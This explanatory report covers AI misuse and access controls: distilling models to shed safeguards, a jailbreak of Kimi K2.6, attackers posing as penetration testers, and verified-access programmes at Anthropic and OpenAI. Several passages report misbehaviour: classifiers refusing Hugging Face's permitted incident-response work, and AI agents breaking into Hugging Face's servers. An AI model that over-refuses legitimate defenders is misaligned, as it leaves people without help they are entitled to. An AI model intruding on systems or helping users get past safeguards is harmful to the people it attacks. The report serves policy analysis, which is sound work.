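Strong safeguards seem to have changed at least one company's behaviour. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking ability, but Fable's cybersecurity safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic says Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

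A distilled model learns to imitate a sample of the original model's answers, so it may do much worse than the original on tasks that the sample leaves out. But Anthropic says its research found that distilling a leading model's general reasoning can help the new model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when few of the exchanges it is trained on concern those subjects. The new model also does not inherit the original's safeguards. If Anthropic's finding is right, distillation could give attackers some of what they would get from stolen weights, especially when the company that distils the original publishes the new model.

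Anthropic says it is highly confident about which companies were responsible, and three US agencies support much of its account. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning that named six Chinese companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. This support is useful but may not be independent, since US developers share their findings with the government.

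China rejects the accusations. The Chinese Embassy in Washington called a similar claim in an April 2026 White House memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The embassy had earlier said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. These statements came months before Anthropic published its September figures, so they don't address the evidence against each company. China has since threatened "countermeasures" if the US uses the allegations to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also mentions the argument that US developers trained their models on pirated books and web articles that they took without permission.

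The accused companies seem to want commercially useful abilities such as programming, not help with planning an attack. The allegations are still relevant to misuse because they show how many accounts a determined organisation can open despite a ban.

### What the public record misses

Most of the evidence about jailbreaks and distillation comes from Anthropic. A company that investigates and publishes more will appear more often in the record, so this doesn't mean that people misuse Claude more than other models. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and it describes its September cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical misuse. By comparison, it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse alone between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its rivals copy its models and that its newest safeguards work.

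Even a developer that disclosed everything it knew could report only what happens on its own service. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of GTG-1002 that it could see only the group's use of Claude. When the chikungunya platform sent blocked requests to another company's model, Anthropic could not see the answers. A Chinese developer of software for targeting air defences used Claude alongside a private model on an internal network, and Anthropic cannot see what the private model did.

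Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to detect. In September 2026, the security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and got it to give instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. CBS News noted that because the weights are public, someone could do the same without the developer knowing. The public heard about this case because Mindgard's researchers wanted to report it.

The record can therefore show that attackers have used a route, and at least how often, but not which route is most common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers detect half of the serious misuse on their own services, but only one in 100 cases on privately run models are detected. If there were 100 cases of each, the public would hear about 50 on developers' services and one on privately run models.

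Investigations that start with the victims can correct some of this bias. A company that responds to a break-in may find the attacker's software and instructions regardless of which model the attacker used, and a decoy like Symantec's can record an attack that no AI developer would have seen. These methods work for hacking because it leaves traces on the victim's computers. They are much less likely to reveal someone using a private model to plan a biological attack.

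## How can access be limited to the right people?

The hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help by claiming to be testing their clients' defences. Real security firms make the same claim truthfully, and a developer can't tell from the wording of a request who is lying. If it refuses everyone, it blocks the firms as well as the hackers. With trusted access, the developer checks who its customers are and what work they do, then relaxes some safeguards for those it approves.

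### Matching requests to credentials

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a general design for limiting access to the right people. In one of its examples, a user asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The user might be a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a virus that evades immunity. A model or classifier can look for signs of the user's purpose in the conversation, but the user may have made those up. An identity document or a professional certificate is harder to fake.

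In his design, the developer and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a credential for each. In biology, for instance, anyone could get basic knowledge, instructions for CRISPR (a gene-editing method) might require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. As the model answers, a classifier identifies the answer's category, and the system looks up the user's credentials. If the user has the credential for that category, the system gives the answer. Otherwise it refuses and tells the user which credential is needed. When the classification is uncertain, the system can keep more detailed records and review the answer before releasing it.

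For requests that models now refuse, Wybitul argues that verification can help legitimate users without making them worse off, since they can still accept the refusal instead of proving who they are. He adds that verification need not make models less safe. That depends on it stopping nearly all attackers, because a forged certificate would unlock answers that the model now refuses to give anyone.

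Requiring verification for questions that models now answer freely would inconvenience some users. But attackers would find it harder to split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts, because the system would refuse the sensitive parts by default. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, though most of the inconvenience would fall on people who work in biology. An identity check costs less than $2 per user, but a biosafety certificate may be hard to get.

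Much of this is theoretical. When Wybitul wrote, nobody had tested whether a classifier could reliably sort answers into such risk categories. He describes three ways to do it:

- Training a separate model for each set of permissions would be very secure, since the forbidden knowledge would be missing from the model. But a developer might need dozens of models.
- Adapting existing classifiers is the most practical option. Attackers could still exploit the fact that a classifier is often less capable than the model it checks.
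- Putting each sensitive subject in its own small module within the model is entirely untested. If it worked, an attacker who kept the virology module from activating, in order to avoid detection, would also lose access to the virology.

Companies now run simpler schemes. They approve a person or organisation for a broad type of work and then loosen the safeguards for that work, without checking a credential for each answer.

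### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose users

In April 2026, Anthropic gave 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that more than 40 other organisations received access. The total reached about 200 in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The partners later moved to Mythos 5.

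OpenAI gave more people access from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, in February 2026. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

The two companies' schemes have since become much more alike. On 6 October, Anthropic combined Project Glasswing with a second programme for security professionals (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The next table compares the current terms, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak.

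| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations | Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations |
| Authorised attacks on systems | Red Team Access, for organisations only, up to 75 people each | Daybreak Red, for organisations only |
| Most restricted access | Specialized Access, for tests of critical systems such as power grids, up to 25 people each | GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval on top of Daybreak Red |
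| Checks on individuals | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie | Identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key; applicants must be at least 18 |
| Safeguards on the strongest general models | All levels include Mythos 5.2, with fewer blocks at higher levels | Daybreak Red reduces refusals on GPT-6 Astra; Daybreak Blue alone does not |
| Records | Retention required, with some exemptions | Approval doesn't exempt a customer from retention |
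| People with access | No current total; about 200 organisations had Mythos in June 2026 | No current total; OpenAI planned for thousands of individuals in April 2026 |

In April, only about 50 organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos. Now an independent researcher can use it after passing the identity check and describing suitable security work. OpenAI has also loosened its terms slightly. It first reduced refusals on Astra only for Daybreak Red customers, but now also does so for Daybreak Blue users whose organisation has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra still requires Red.

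Organisations that want to run authorised attacks must provide more evidence. A testing firm can show Anthropic a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A company's own attack team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to this level without a new review for the models they already use.

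Some of these checks depend on the applicant's honesty. Organisations attest that they have controls such as background checks and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. An attestation gives Anthropic grounds to remove a member who lied, but it is weaker protection than an inspection.

Approval doesn't turn off every safeguard. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data at every level. Its biology safeguards also stay on, and life scientists apply through another programme. OpenAI's customers have to switch Daybreak on to get fewer refusals, so ordinary requests from an approved organisation keep the standard safeguards.

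Anthropic used a test of multi-stage attacks to measure how much its levels matter. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten challenges five times, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

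An attacker who got Defense Access under a false name would therefore gain little help with this kind of attack unless they also had a jailbreak, while one who got Red Team Access would gain nearly all the help they wanted. This is a reason to make Red Team Access much harder to get. But Anthropic's figures come only from attacks, so they don't show how often the safeguards still interrupt the defensive work that each level is supposed to allow.

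### Giving people results instead of the model

A developer can also let people benefit from a restricted model without letting them write prompts for it. In August 2026, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code. The customer sees the weaknesses it finds and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model to turn a weakness into an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to the model.

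This greatly reduces what an impostor can do, but an attacker who submits someone else's code could still use the resulting list of unrepaired weaknesses. Claude Security is meant only for code the customer owns, so its safety partly depends on whether Anthropic can tell who owns the code. Open-source code is public anyway, and an attacker might learn little from scanning it that a capable open-weight model couldn't also find.

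Anthropic applies the same distinction to companies that want to serve their own customers. These companies can apply to sell a service in which their staff use Claude and deliver the finished work, or a defensive product whose users can't direct the model. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model freely. OpenAI prohibits Daybreak members from passing on their access.

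### Records, bans and shared warnings

Checking a user once at the start can't show what that user will do later, so both companies combine verification with monitoring. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says anyone who uses Mythos models must accept 30 days of data retention by default, the same period Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.

Thirty days of records is enough to investigate a burst of suspicious requests but may not be enough to investigate a slow project. Suppose an attacker sends ten sensitive requests a month for six months. An investigator would see only about ten of the 60. The company could partly compensate by keeping its earlier warnings about the account after deleting the conversations.

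Some approved organisations can avoid retention. If they already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models, Anthropic lets them keep it in the verification programme for their internal work. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic currently admits only organisations with an exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of warnings that the programme normally requires. Anthropic would know who these users are but have fewer records of what they did, even though their safeguards are relaxed. To address this, Anthropic plans to run automated monitoring on records that the customer stores. This would protect confidential data, though investigators might have to ask a customer suspected of misuse for the evidence.

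Bans are more effective when they apply to a verified person or company instead of an email address. Alibaba and the operator of the chikungunya platform both soon got around bans on their accounts. With trusted access, a banned user needs another identity that passes the check to return. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical key, which makes it more expensive to open many individual accounts, but these costs are trivial to a state. Anthropic takes one application per organisation and can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

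Even a perfect ban covers only one company's models, and the chikungunya platform could already fall back on another developer's. If developers warned each other about people they had banned, another company could look more closely at those people's accounts. Developers could share technical signs of misuse, such as patterns in how a group creates accounts, without sharing whole conversations. Sharing names would be more effective, but a researcher whom one company wrongly banned might then lose access to every leading model. A warning should therefore prompt the next company to investigate before it imposes its own ban.

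### How trusted access fails

An attacker may pass the identity check with false documents. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue reported attacks involving AI-generated documents or deepfakes in the previous year. The figure covers attacks on companies in general and doesn't show how many succeeded, but it suggests that a photo of a passport and a selfie are no longer strong evidence on their own. At its second level, Anthropic also asks for accredited testers, clients and a public record of the company's work, which makes a false company harder to create.

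Attackers can also take over a real member's account, as some have done with ordinary customers' accounts. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it no longer allows long-lived keys at that level. The suspected ShinyHunters hackers used one stolen key for about three weeks. Weekly replacement would have cut that to a week at most, unless they could steal the new key too. Replacing keys wouldn't stop an employee who abuses their authorised access.

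The risk grows with the number of approved organisations. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in. With 50 organisations, there is a 39% chance that at least one will do so in a given year. With 200, the chance is 87%. If each of the 200 gave 25 people access, the developer would be relying on 5,000 people and the computers they use.

A larger circle can still be worthwhile because more members can repair more systems, and the developer can cut off an attacker who takes over an account. But the calculation shows why the developer shouldn't treat membership as proof of safety, and why it makes sense to give most members only the defensive level.

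The hardest failure to prevent is harmful work by an expert with real credentials. The five biology cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved working scientists. Some might have qualified for a biosafety certificate, which shows that a person can handle dangerous material safely but not what they intend to do with it. Anthropic's regional restrictions would have excluded some of these scientists if it had known where they were. But a location check would also exclude harmless researchers in the same country, and it would not stop a malicious expert elsewhere.

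Credentials work better in cybersecurity than in biology because the developer can ask users to prove that they have permission from a system's owner. A penetration tester with a signed contract can show that the work is authorised, not just that they are trustworthy. Biology has no equivalent owner who could authorise research on a virus, although a laboratory's safety committee might be able to vouch for a particular project.

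### The investigators who could not use Claude

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers over a weekend in July 2026, the company had to work out what they had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its security team first tried hosted models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, the material that cybersecurity classifiers are designed to detect. The safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

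The team switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. With AI's help, the team did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, including the passwords and keys it mentioned, inside the company.

These were false alarms by Anthropic's own standards, because it lists log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware among the benign uses it doesn't intend Fable 5's classifiers to block. So the case is evidence of inaccurate classifiers more than of a deliberate decision to refuse defenders. Verification could still have helped, because a developer can tolerate more suspicious-looking requests from a company it has already checked.

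But a company has to get verified before it needs help. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, so a company that applied on the Saturday of a weekend attack might get in on Monday. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. If a small company can't afford the hardware, applying early for trusted access is more realistic.

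David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, wrote that the "guardrails actually impaired defensive security" in this case, and he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that defenders in the middle of an attack need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code. He sees open models as the fastest way to give all defenders the abilities attackers already have. His company's business depends on open models, but its experience still supports his point about refusals.

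Sacks's argument is persuasive for abilities that open models already have, since blocking those in hosted models mainly hinders people who follow the rules. The argument is much weaker for the newest abilities. UK AISI estimates that open models lag several months behind on cybersecurity. Removing the safeguards from hosted models would give attackers the newest abilities that much sooner. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

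### Fairness, privacy and power

Trusted access gives some defenders a head start over others. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so Glasswing partners were mostly US companies. The June expansion covered more than 15 countries and added hospitals, water systems and power grids, but Anthropic didn't name the new members. A small hospital outside the programme may face the same attackers as a bank inside it. Wybitul raises a related concern that some certificates don't exist in every country, and suggests that developers could individually approve researchers who can't get them.

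One good reply is that giving everyone access at once would also give it to attackers, so an unequal head start may be better than none. Another is that when a member repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits. Help Net Security reported that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. But these were in the partners' own systems, and finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. It announced free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to critical infrastructure operators, which could help organisations that lack the staff to use Mythos well.

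Members also give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Security teams' records could be especially sensitive, because they may describe weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet. A thief who stole 30 days of these records might be able to exploit those weaknesses without the model. Letting customers store their own records and deleting records on time both reduce this danger. Some loss of privacy is hard to avoid, though, since a developer that knows nothing about its users can't tell defenders from attackers.

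The hardest objection concerns who decides which organisations get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can offer its clients something that an excluded competitor can't. Anthropic also sells its own security product, so it may be deciding on applications from its competitors.

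Government involvement only partly solves this. Officials may know about threats that a company can't see, so there is good reason to consult them about people who want to test power grids. But when the US government helps review applicants, an organisation in another country may need US approval to test its own infrastructure. Identity checks could also make it easier to enforce a ban on foreign users, such as the June 2026 ban, which Anthropic had no reliable way to apply at the time.

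Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also set the entry criteria and hear appeals, which would reduce the companies' power over their competitors. For now, applicants rejected from Anthropic's programme can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too.
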